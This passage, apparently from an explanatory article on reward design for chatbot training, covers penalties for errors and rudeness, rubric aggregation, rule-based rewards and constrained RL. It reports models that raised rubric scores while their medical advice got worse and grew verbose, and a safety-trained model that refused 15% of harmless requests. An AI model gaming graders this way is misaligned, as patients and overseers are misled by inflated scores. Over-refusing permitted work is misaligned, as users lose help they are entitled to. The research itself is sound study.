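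For a while, it was doubtful that one model could learn to follow a stated penalty. Other researchers had trained models with a single fixed penalty, or a separate model for each penalty. When Wu and colleagues trained one model on many penalties at once, its rate of false answers hardly changed with the stated confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes that failure largely to how the training algorithm normalized the scores. With the normalization corrected, a 4-billion-parameter model declined more questions as the target rose from 10% to 90%. The share it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

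That is real control, but 81% is still below the 90% target. The threshold formula assumes that the policy accurately estimates its own chance of being right, and an overconfident policy will answer too often at any k.

A few very large penalties can also dominate training. He and colleagues address this by gradually moving toward a version in which every score is multiplied by 1 − t. At t = 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.1, a wrong one −0.9 and an abstention 0, so the threshold remains 0.9. A designer who uses this method also has to shrink the rudeness penalty, from 0.3 to 0.03. If it stays at 0.3, the rude correct answer scores −0.2, which is lower than the 0 for "I am not sure."

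*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing k for training. The policy states a confidence with each answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer has a squared difference of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. On average, the policy loses least by stating its true chance of being right. Someone still has to decide how low the confidence may be before the user sees "I am not sure" instead of the answer, so this method postpones the choice of k until the chatbot is in use.

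Scoring may also be only part of the cause of false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can avoid them on every possible input. The other is that people who rate answers prefer ones that agree with them. The arithmetic still holds despite the proof, since a large enough k can always reduce false answers by making the policy answer less often, though it can't supply knowledge the policy lacks. The raters' preference matters more here, because if the graders who judge courtesy also like agreement, a penalty for rudeness will work against the penalty for error whenever a user is mistaken.

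### A dosage question and small talk

The right penalties depend on how much a mistake or an insult harms the person asking. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's weight limit.

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler. A wrong dose could injure the child, so a designer may want the chatbot to answer only if it is 99% sure, which means setting k to 99. The designer should also keep r well below 1, because a curt answer with the correct dose helps the parent far more than a polite non-answer. At r = 0.3, politeness can make up for a loss of at most 0.3 points of accuracy.

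Now suppose that a lonely user, chatting about old songs, gives the wrong year for one of them. A mistake by the chatbot would do little harm, so perhaps k = 0.1, but rudeness would spoil the company the user came for. Here r = 1.2 is defensible, even though it ranks a polite mistake about the year (−0.1) above a rude correction (−0.2), an order that would be indefensible for the dose.

The score for "I am not sure" need not be 0 either. A parent who gets no answer at two in the morning may guess, so a bare non-answer might deserve a negative score. If it scores s, the confidence threshold for answering becomes (k + s)/(1 + k), so with k = 9 and s = −1 it falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A reply that admits doubt and gives a pharmacist's number does less harm and could still score 0.

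Using different penalties for different questions requires a way to classify the questions. A message that describes a party and ends by asking whether sleeping pills are all right after three glasses of wine looks like small talk until its last few words. If a program classifies it as small talk, the penalty is k = 0.1 instead of k = 99. Mistaking a question about a song for a serious one only makes the chatbot too cautious, so it is safer to treat unclear cases as serious.

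Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalties in shared tests on real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would rather state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one. In the later version, they acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. The designer of a single chatbot therefore has to choose one for them, but knows more about them than the designer of a shared test does.

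### Points assigned by experts

Trial and error produced driving rewards that made a crash every 120 meters acceptable. The simplest alternative is to have people who know the consequences choose the numbers. In HealthBench, for example, physicians' rubrics assign points to each criterion. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the points run from −10 to 10 and are never 0. A grader model decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the total of the points for the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the highest total it could have earned. The overall result is the average over all conversations, weighted equally.

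An expert might write three criteria for the question about 91: 7 points for saying that it is not prime, −7 for saying that it is, and −2 for belittling the user. The highest possible total is 7.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 7 | 1 |
| Correct and rude | 5 | 0.71 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and polite | −7 | −1 |
| Wrong and rude | −9 | −1.29 |

The expert has chosen k = 1 and r = 2/7, or about 0.29, without thinking about either value. Unlike the earlier toy rubric, this one also distinguishes an honest expression of doubt from a friendly but false answer, because it has a negative criterion for false claims.

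Points are easy to write and easy for others to question, but the expert's exchange rates depend on details that have nothing to do with medicine. If the expert adds nine more criteria worth 7 points each, the highest total becomes 70, and the same insult lowers the score by 0.03 instead of 0.29. Also, with one criterion for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, each worth a whole number of points, k can't exceed 10, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.91. To demand 99% confidence in a dose, the expert has to penalize the same mistake several times.

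Raising negative scores to zero can also weaken a penalty. HealthBench counts an average below zero as zero, but a single conversation can still score below zero. If a designer used the points as a training reward and raised every negative score to zero, the polite wrong answer would earn the same as "I am not sure", and guessing would again be the better strategy.

### Weights fitted to a ranking

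People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to say by how many points. OpenAI used this in 2024 when it trained models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that human raters with loose instructions relied on their own preferences. For requests about self-harm, some raters favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. With rule-based rewards, the researchers instead rank the kinds of answers from best to worst, and a computer finds weights that produce that ranking.

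They began with 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply. The proposition "judgmental" is true if the reply criticizes the user's request or values, as in "That request is reprehensible." Others cover insults, threats, apologies, and whether the reply is complete and accurate.

Rules then turn the propositions into a ranking. If the chatbot should refuse a request, the best reply apologizes briefly and declines. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply that contains the forbidden material ranks last.

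During training, a grader model reads each reply and estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The total reward is

total = s + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ... + w_Nφ_N,

where s is the score from a reward model that had learned only from people's judgments of helpfulness, and each w is a weight. The sum also includes the probabilities that the reply belongs to each of five quality classes, such as "ideal", which makes 20 terms for a request that the chatbot should firmly refuse.

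To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request to refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with forbidden content. The rules supplied the order, so nobody had to rank the replies by hand. For each pair of a better and a worse reply, the fitting procedure computes the hinge loss,

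loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better)),

and adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. The loss for a pair is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose that the reward model gives the polite correct answer about 91 a score of 2.0 and the rude one 2.4, perhaps because it scores short replies higher. The grader gives the polite answer a 0.1 probability of being judgmental and the rude one 0.9. If w is the weight on "judgmental", the loss is max(0, 1.4 + 0.8w), which falls from 1.4 at w = 0 to zero at w = −1.75. The penalty is therefore larger if the reward model scores the rude answer even higher, or if the grader's two probabilities are closer together. A designer setting the penalty by hand would have trouble accounting for either difference.

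The method's weakness is that a ranking doesn't specify how much accuracy politeness is worth. Suppose we leave out the reward model and fit two numbers, a reward a for correctness and a penalty r for rudeness, to a ranking that runs, from best to worst, polite and correct, rude and correct, polite and wrong, rude and wrong. All the losses are zero when r is at least 1 and a is at least r + 1, so the smallest such weights are r = 1 and a = 2. If we rescale them so that a correct answer is worth 1, r becomes 0.5, which means politeness would offset a 50-point loss of accuracy. This rate comes from the hinge loss rather than the designer, because the loss requires the same lead of 1 point for every pair, whether the worse reply is a little curt or false.

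### What rule-based rewards achieved

The method used human labels only to tune the grader. The researchers marked the propositions in 518 replies by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs well. Larger graders were more accurate. Across four models, from smallest to largest, average accuracy on these replies was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%. The largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, was better at scoring rudeness than correctness. It was right about insulting language 99% of the time and about judgmental language 91% of the time, but only 83% of the time about whether a reply was complete and accurate.

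The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on human safety ratings and one trained only for helpfulness. Team members judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The last column is the F1 score, which is high only if both other figures are high.

| Training | Avoids unsafe content (%) | Answers safe requests (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
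| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Training on human ratings made the model safer, but the model also refused 15% of harmless requests. Rule-based rewards avoided most of those unnecessary refusals. They clearly outperformed human ratings, but their 1.3-point lead over helpfulness training could be due to chance. The test included only 70 requests that the model should have refused, and the judges were researchers who knew the rules well.

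The human ratings also needed fixing before the comparison. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, because the data included too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. Mu and colleagues cite this as an advantage of written rules, since a designer can correct a rule much faster than they can collect new ratings.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave the five quality classes fixed scores of 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1/3 and −1 instead of fitting weights, and added these to the reward model's score. A mid-sized model trained this way wrote only 2.9% of its refusals in the ideal style. When the researchers multiplied all five scores by 10, this rose to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for fitted weights. Multiplying the scores did not change their proportions, so the gain came from making the rules count for more relative to the reward model. The effect of a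 penalty for rudeness therefore depends on the size of the other scores in the sum.

Fitting did not win on every measure. The model with the multiplied scores produced unsafe content less often than the one with fitted weights (1.4% against 5.5%), but it refused more harmless requests (12.3% against 6.3%). (Two column headings in the paper's table of raw results appear to be swapped. Read the other way round, the table agrees with the text.)

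Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, where few people could state the rules. They suggest using the reward model to score subjective qualities and using rules for specific faults.

### Weights narrowed down by comparisons

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer can also find an exchange rate by comparing imaginary track records. The reward is a weighted sum of measured outcomes, and at the start any set of weights within broad limits is possible. The designer looks at two track records and says which is preferable. The answer rules out every set of weights that would give the other a higher score. The procedure then generates a new pair, chosen so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining sets, ideally about half.

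With only one unknown weight, this is like guessing a number by halving the range. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the penalty for rudeness, r, is between 0 and 1. The first question might be whether the designer would rather have a chatbot that is always right and always rude, or one that is always polite and right half the time. If the designer prefers the rude one, r is below 0.5. The table follows a designer who gives courtesy a fairly low weight.

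| Accuracy of the polite chatbot | Preferred chatbot | What remains possible for r |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | rude | 0 to 0.5 |
| 75% | rude | 0 to 0.25 |
| 87.5% | rude | 0 to 0.125 |
| 93.75% | rude | 0 to 0.063 |
| 96.9% | polite | 0.031 to 0.063 |

Five answers have narrowed the range to a width of about 0.03. This designer would not accept the warm models' 7-point loss. The designer can find k by answering similar questions. For example, preferring nine right answers and one wrong one to ten replies of "I am not sure" implies that k is below 9.

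The designer would learn much less from comparing two single replies. Preferring the rude correct answer about 91 to the polite wrong one shows only that r is less than 1 + k. The imagined track records determine the rate because they let the designer compare any amount of courtesy with any amount of accuracy.

The number of questions stays manageable for a short list of criteria. For n weights, it grows roughly in proportion to n log(n/ε), where ε is the error the designer will tolerate, so each halving of the error adds about the same number of questions. To keep the list short, Shi and Knox have the designer ask why each objective matters before making any comparisons, until "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimize time." A designer would probably merge "courteous" and "friendly" in the same way.

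The framework is a proposal, presented without an experiment with real designers. Its main advantage, that the answers can never contradict one another, is also a risk. Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so some weights remain whichever answer the designer gives. If a careless first answer rules out the true value of r, no later contradiction will reveal the mistake. Later answers will only narrow the range toward the cutoff set by the first answer. Asking a few of the early questions again in different words would be a quick check.

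The procedure also assumes that a weighted sum can express what the designer wants. When the question is about the toddler's medicine, a designer may choose the accurate chatbot every time, however small its advantage. After twenty such choices, r is below one in a million. That may reflect the designer's view that no amount of courtesy makes up for a wrong dose. But with r that small, a kind correct answer and a rude correct answer get almost the same reward, even though the designer may care a good deal about the difference.

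## Deciding how the scores combine

A designer can change the aggregation (the rule that combines several scores into one reward) instead of shrinking the weight on courtesy nearly to zero.

The examples below combine two scores for each reply about 91. C is 1 if the reply is correct and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 if it is polite and 0 otherwise. "I am not sure" and "Great question! Yes, it is" both have C = 0 and P = 1, so the rules below treat them alike unless the designer also subtracts a penalty for false claims.

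### A weighted sum

With a weight of 0.3 on politeness, the weighted sum is

reward = C + 0.3P.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1.3 | +0.72 |
| Correct and rude | 1.0 | +0.42 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.3 | −0.28 |
| Wrong and polite | 0.3 | −0.28 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | −0.58 |

This form is the default in training with rubrics, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Its main attraction is that politeness affects the reward on every question, whether or not the model answers correctly.

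Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a grader scores answers between 0 and 1. For correctness, it gives right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, and for politeness, it gives polite answers 0.7 and rude ones 0.6. The grader ranks the answers properly on both criteria, but with equal weights, correctness changes the reward seven times as much as politeness does. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reduces this imbalance by transforming each score before adding it.

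### Bonuses, penalties and long conversations

Subtracting 0.3 for rudeness instead of adding 0.3 for politeness lowers all five scores by 0.3, so the advantages don't change. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a constant in a reward for shorter reasoning does not change which policy is best.

The equivalence holds when each question gets one reply and one score, but not when the designer scores every message in a conversation, because the total bonus then depends on the number of messages. The table assumes the chatbot solves the user's problem, which earns 1 point.

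| Conversation | Bonus of 0.3 per polite message | Penalty of 0.3 per rude message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 polite messages | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 polite messages | 4 | 1 |
| 2 rude messages | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 rude messages | 1 | −2 |

A chatbot earns more under the bonus by politely dragging out the conversation. Under the penalty, a chatbot that has not yet learned to be polite scores higher by giving up after one rude message (−0.3) than by solving the problem in ten (−2).

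Averaging politeness over the messages removes the reward for stalling, but it lets the chatbot reduce the effect of a rude message by sending more polite ones. One rude message lowers the average by a half in a conversation of two messages and by only a tenth in a conversation of ten. The designer could also give the whole conversation one politeness score, which is 1 only if no message is rude. A bonus for politeness and a penalty for rudeness are then equivalent again, but rude messages after the first don't lower the score any further.

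### How small criteria outweigh a large one

With two criteria, weighting politeness below correctness is enough to rank the rude correct answer above the polite wrong one. A long rubric is harder to control. Suppose a rubric for "Is 91 prime?" has ten equally weighted items. Two are the verdict and the factors, and the other eight include a definition of primes, a worked example and an encouraging close. A reply that gets the verdict and factors wrong but meets the other eight earns 0.8, while "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13" earns 0.2. This is compensation, in which an answer makes up for failing an important criterion by meeting easier ones.

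*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how compensation affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions. The reward was a weighted sum over a rubric of roughly 30 criteria for each question. They scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria measure whether the reply makes the right decision for the user, for instance by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

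Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

The trained model's replies were also about four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

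The researchers' explanation is that a sum gives a fixed amount for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, and the model already knows how to write the reminder. They checked this incentive without training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed:

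- naming an extra medical item without analyzing it: +7.3 points
- naming only a topic: −0.4
- recommending a needless, risky test: +0.3
- deleting the key recommendation: −0.9
- rewording the answer without changing its meaning: +1.1

The last figure shows roughly how noisy the grader is, and only the first change has an effect clearly larger than that noise. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more item gains about 6 points. Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material to the untrained model's answers raised the reward by 22.7 points. Any designer can run a test like this before training, and it requires only grading.

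### Length, weights and other suspects

Several other causes could explain the fall in appropriateness, so the researchers changed them one at a time and kept the weighted sum.

Halving the maximum length made the replies 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Another version tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before, which is discouraging for a designer who hopes to prevent compensation by choosing better weights. Other researchers adjust weights during training, but according to *Focal Reward* (2026), they mainly do so for broad objectives rather than for the individual criteria of a rubric.

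The score fell under all three graders, but by different amounts. The figures above are from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model at 33.7 and the trained one at 14.4, and a grader from the same family as the training grader scored them at 78.0 and 69.8.

A strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model protected appropriateness. At the strongest setting, appropriateness was 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned much less of what the rubric rewarded.

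Finally, the researchers trained a model to imitate high-scoring example answers from the collection that supplied the rubrics. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the collection itself did not cause the harm.

### A gate

A gate gives credit for style only if the answer is correct:

reward = C × (1 + 0.3P).

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1.3 | +0.84 |
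| Correct and rude | 1.0 | +0.54 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | −0.46 |
| Wrong and polite | 0 | −0.46 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | −0.46 |

A polite wrong answer can no longer score higher than a right one, even if the designer raises the weight on politeness from 0.3 to 3. But if the model gets a question wrong in all eight attempts, all eight replies score 0, and training does nothing to discourage the rude ones. If the model has a probability q of being right, politeness adds only 0.3q to the reward on average, which is 0.27 on a question it gets right 90% of the time and 0.03 on one it gets right 10% of the time. Training therefore encourages politeness least on the questions the model most often gets wrong.

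The gate also doesn't stop a policy from trading accuracy for politeness across many questions. Suppose a rude policy is right 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 on average. A polite policy earns 1.3 times its accuracy, so it scores higher if its accuracy is above 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. Politeness can therefore make up for a loss of up to about 16 percentage points in accuracy. That is better than the 30 points under the weighted sum, but a designer who chose the gate to protect accuracy might not expect any loss.

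Published gates are often more elaborate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one for rubrics in which some criteria are essential. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. The reward is also zero if the answer gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages. Otherwise, the reward is the usual weighted sum.

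*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) applies the idea to individual criteria. Its method uses a graph to record which criteria depend on others, and reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites are probably unmet. For the question about 91, an item for explaining the factorization would earn little if the factors were wrong, while an item for courtesy could still earn credit. Such a graph can let training continue to reward politeness on hard questions, but someone has to specify the dependencies.

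### All-or-nothing groups

A stricter rule gives credit only for answers that are both correct and polite:

reward = C × P.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1 | +0.8 |
| Correct and rude | 0 | −0.2 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wrong and polite | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | −0.2 |

This rule scores an insult as low as a false answer. A policy that is always rude learns nothing from it, not even to be correct. Adding criteria makes the problem worse. If a policy meets each of five independent criteria half the time, it meets all five in one reply out of 32, and about 78% of groups of eight replies contain no success. A similar rule makes more sense for a mathematical proof. Shan and Shao list a reward that multiplies the scores of the separate steps, so one bad step lowers the score of the whole solution.

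The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* use a compromise. They divide a rubric into two to five groups, require every criterion within a group, and add up the groups:

reward = (sum of the weights of the groups fully met) / (sum of all the weights).

A group's weight is the total weight of its criteria. Raising the chance of meeting one criterion now helps only in proportion to the chance that the policy meets all the others in its group. In a group of three, if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, the chance of meeting both is 0.81. At 20%, it is 0.04, so a policy gains little by meeting easy criteria in groups it otherwise fails.

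A language model sorts the criteria into groups once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model turned 32 criteria into four groups covering emergency recognition, possible causes, the expected examination, and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the reply presents the situation as non-urgent.

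The researchers compared this reward with several relatives, using the same medical questions and the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, explicit failure clauses removed | 34.9 | 34.5 |
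| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| The whole rubric as one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused at least part of the harm. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential either, because partial credit worked about as well. So did a single mark from a grader that read the whole rubric, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. None of these alternatives scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Treating the whole rubric as one group gave every reply the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled replies, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

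The content of the rubric mattered too. Adding a criterion that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as large a gain as grouping produced. Adding it to the rewritten groups raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is close to what the physicians' criteria test, but a designer could still use it. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed gaps in the rubric for a similar decline, and these results suggest that both the gaps and the weighted sum contribute.

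### What grouping leaves unsolved

Even with groups and failure clauses, training lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 36.8. The researchers reply that the untrained model scores well by giving cautious answers that omit most of what the rubrics require. This is a fair criticism of the answers' coverage, but a patient may still be better served by the cautious answer.

Part of the problem is that groups can compensate for one another. In the car-accident rubric, the emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so a reply that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 75% of the reward. In the edits, a needless test lowers the grouped reward by 5.8 points, but deleting the key recommendation lowers it by only 2.2, about as much as naming an extra item raises it. Replies still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

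Two of the researchers' other results look better for patients. The model trained to imitate good answers matched the one trained with the grouped reward on coverage and far exceeded it on appropriateness, but imitation did more damage elsewhere. At 8 billion parameters, imitation lowered the score on a graduate-level science test by 12 points. Combining the grouped reward with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model gave scores of 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

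All of these scores come from language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex replies it was only 0.45, against 0.57 for the average physician. The researchers also asked two judge models to compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

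| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the model trained on the weighted sum. In science they disagreed almost completely, apparently because DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored more complete answers even when they were longer. The judges also disagreed about whether training on the grouped reward improved on the untrained model's medical answers. On a test that rewards exhaustive answers to research questions, the model trained on the grouped reward scored 61.1 and the one trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9. A weighted sum may therefore be good enough for a chatbot that mostly helps with essays. The case against it is strongest where one decision matters more than everything else in the reply.

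### Strict priority for correctness

A designer might conclude that courtesy should never cost any accuracy. Under strict priority, policy A is better than policy B if

accuracy(A) > accuracy(B), or the accuracies are equal and A is more polite.

Training needs a number for each answer, and the nearest simple one is a sum with a tiny weight, such as C + 0.001P.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
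| Correct and polite | 1.001 | +0.600 |
| Correct and rude | 1.000 | +0.599 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.001 | −0.400 |
| Wrong and polite | 0.001 | −0.400 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | −0.401 |

The answers are ranked as the designer wanted, but training reinforces the two correct answers almost equally unless the algorithm rescales the rewards. When whole policies are compared under strict priority, the more accurate one ranks higher, however small its lead and however rude it is. Politeness matters only when two policies are exactly tied on accuracy, which almost never happens. A chatbot that insults everyone and is right 90.01% of the time beats one that is always polite and right 90% of the time, a difference of one answer on a test of 10,000 questions.

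Treating small differences as ties creates a new problem. Suppose accuracies within one percentage point count as equal, and compare three chatbots:

- X is right 91.6% of the time and always rude.
- Y is right 90.8% of the time and rude half the time.
- Z is right 90% of the time and never rude.

Y beats X and Z beats Y, because the accuracies in each pair tie and the more polite chatbot wins. But X beats Z, because its accuracy is 1.6 points higher. No reward can express these circular preferences, since X would have to score higher than Z, Z higher than Y, and Y higher than X.

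### A limit on rude answers

Instead of ranking the two aims, the designer can say how much rudeness is tolerable and ask for the most accurate policy within that limit:

maximize accuracy, with at most 2% of answers rude.

To train toward this goal, an algorithm uses the reward C − λR, where R is 1 for a rude answer and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the penalty λ after each batch:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (share of rude answers − 0.02)).

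The number η sets how fast λ changes. If η is 1 and the first three batches are 40%, 25% and 10% rude, λ rises from 0 to 0.38, then 0.61, then 0.69. λ stays there if the next batch is exactly 2% rude, and falls if it is less than 2% rude.

| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.38 | λ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and rude | 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
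| Wrong and polite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and rude | 0 | −0.38 | −0.69 |

At each moment this is an ordinary weighted sum, but a fixed weight can't always achieve the same result. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time if it is always polite and 77% if it is always rude, and its accuracy rises evenly between the two. The best policy is then never rude if the fixed penalty for rudeness is above 0.07, and always rude if it is below. Under the limit, the best policy is instead rude in 2% of its answers and right 70.14% of the time, and λ hovers around 0.07 without the designer having to choose that value.

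A limit on the average doesn't control who receives the rude answers, so all of them could go to users who ask the same question twice. One remedy is to keep a separate penalty for each kind of question. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does something similar for systems that work through a task in many steps on a fixed budget. It limits the share of runs that exceed the budget and adjusts a separate penalty for each budget size. If a penalty settles at a positive value below its maximum, the share of runs that exceed the budget equals the limit. Each run counts once, however many steps it takes, which also suits conversations of different lengths.

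### Training with limits in practice

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to training from human preferences. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. They then maximized average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. They would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

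After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Each round also added new human judgments, and the later rounds added questions designed to provoke harmful answers, so the adjustable penalty does not account for all of the improvement. In a more direct comparison, the researchers tried seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. The very small and very large ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjusted penalty. A finer search between the fixed values might have narrowed the gap.

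The cost model scores each answer on an unbounded scale, so harmless answers can still offset a harmful one in the average. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using yes-or-no costs, so the limit applies to the share of cases that incur a cost. Their weights on the main reward and the penalties always add up to 1, and if the policy keeps breaking a limit, weight gradually shifts from the main reward to the penalties. If the grader wrongly calls 3% of polite answers rude, the policy cannot meet a 2% limit, and the weight on correctness could shrink toward zero.

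A cap on the style penalty can keep a correct answer from scoring below a wrong one. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on average length, another part of style. An answer of L tokens (words or pieces of words) has no penalty up to the limit B, and a penalty of λ(L − B)/B beyond it. The weight λ can be no higher than B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer allowed. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, λ is at most 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, even the longest correct answer then scores no lower than a short wrong one. For rudeness, a cap just below 1 would keep the rude correct answer above the polite wrong one. If the cap prevents the policy from meeting the length limit, average length stays above the limit, so the designer still has to decide whether correctness or brevity matters more.

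LACONIC cut the average length of one small model's answers from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens on four mathematics tests, while accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. A second model's average fell from 9,940 to 2,914 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Both averages exceed the limits set in training, which were 2,000 and 1,500 tokens. The algorithm adjusts its penalty using the training questions, so answers to other questions may still exceed the limit.

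Later work addresses other weaknesses of *Safe RLHF*. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* requires training three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the one that *Safe RLHF* adjusts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

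*Safe RLHF* also offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. A sample can mislead. A chatbot that is rude in 3% of its answers has about a one in five chance of giving at most one rude answer in a sample of 100, and so appearing to meet a 2% limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore replaces the limit on the average with a requirement that the model meet the limit with high probability. Showing this with a sample of 100 answers would require the observed share of rude answers to be well below 2%. Even if a chatbot passed only when the sample had no rude answers, one whose true rate is exactly 2% would pass 13% of the time.

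## What the training algorithm does to the chosen weights

Once a designer has chosen the weights and the rule that combines them, every answer has a reward. The policy, however, learns from the advantage. The simple formula used so far, the reward minus the group's mean, keeps the designer's numbers in proportion. Doubling the penalty for rudeness doubles the gap between a polite answer and an equally correct rude one. GRPO in its original form also divides:

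A = (R − m) / s.

Here R is the answer's total reward, m is the group's mean reward, and s is the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from the mean. Dividing by s puts all groups on the same scale, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10.

### How a penalty cancels

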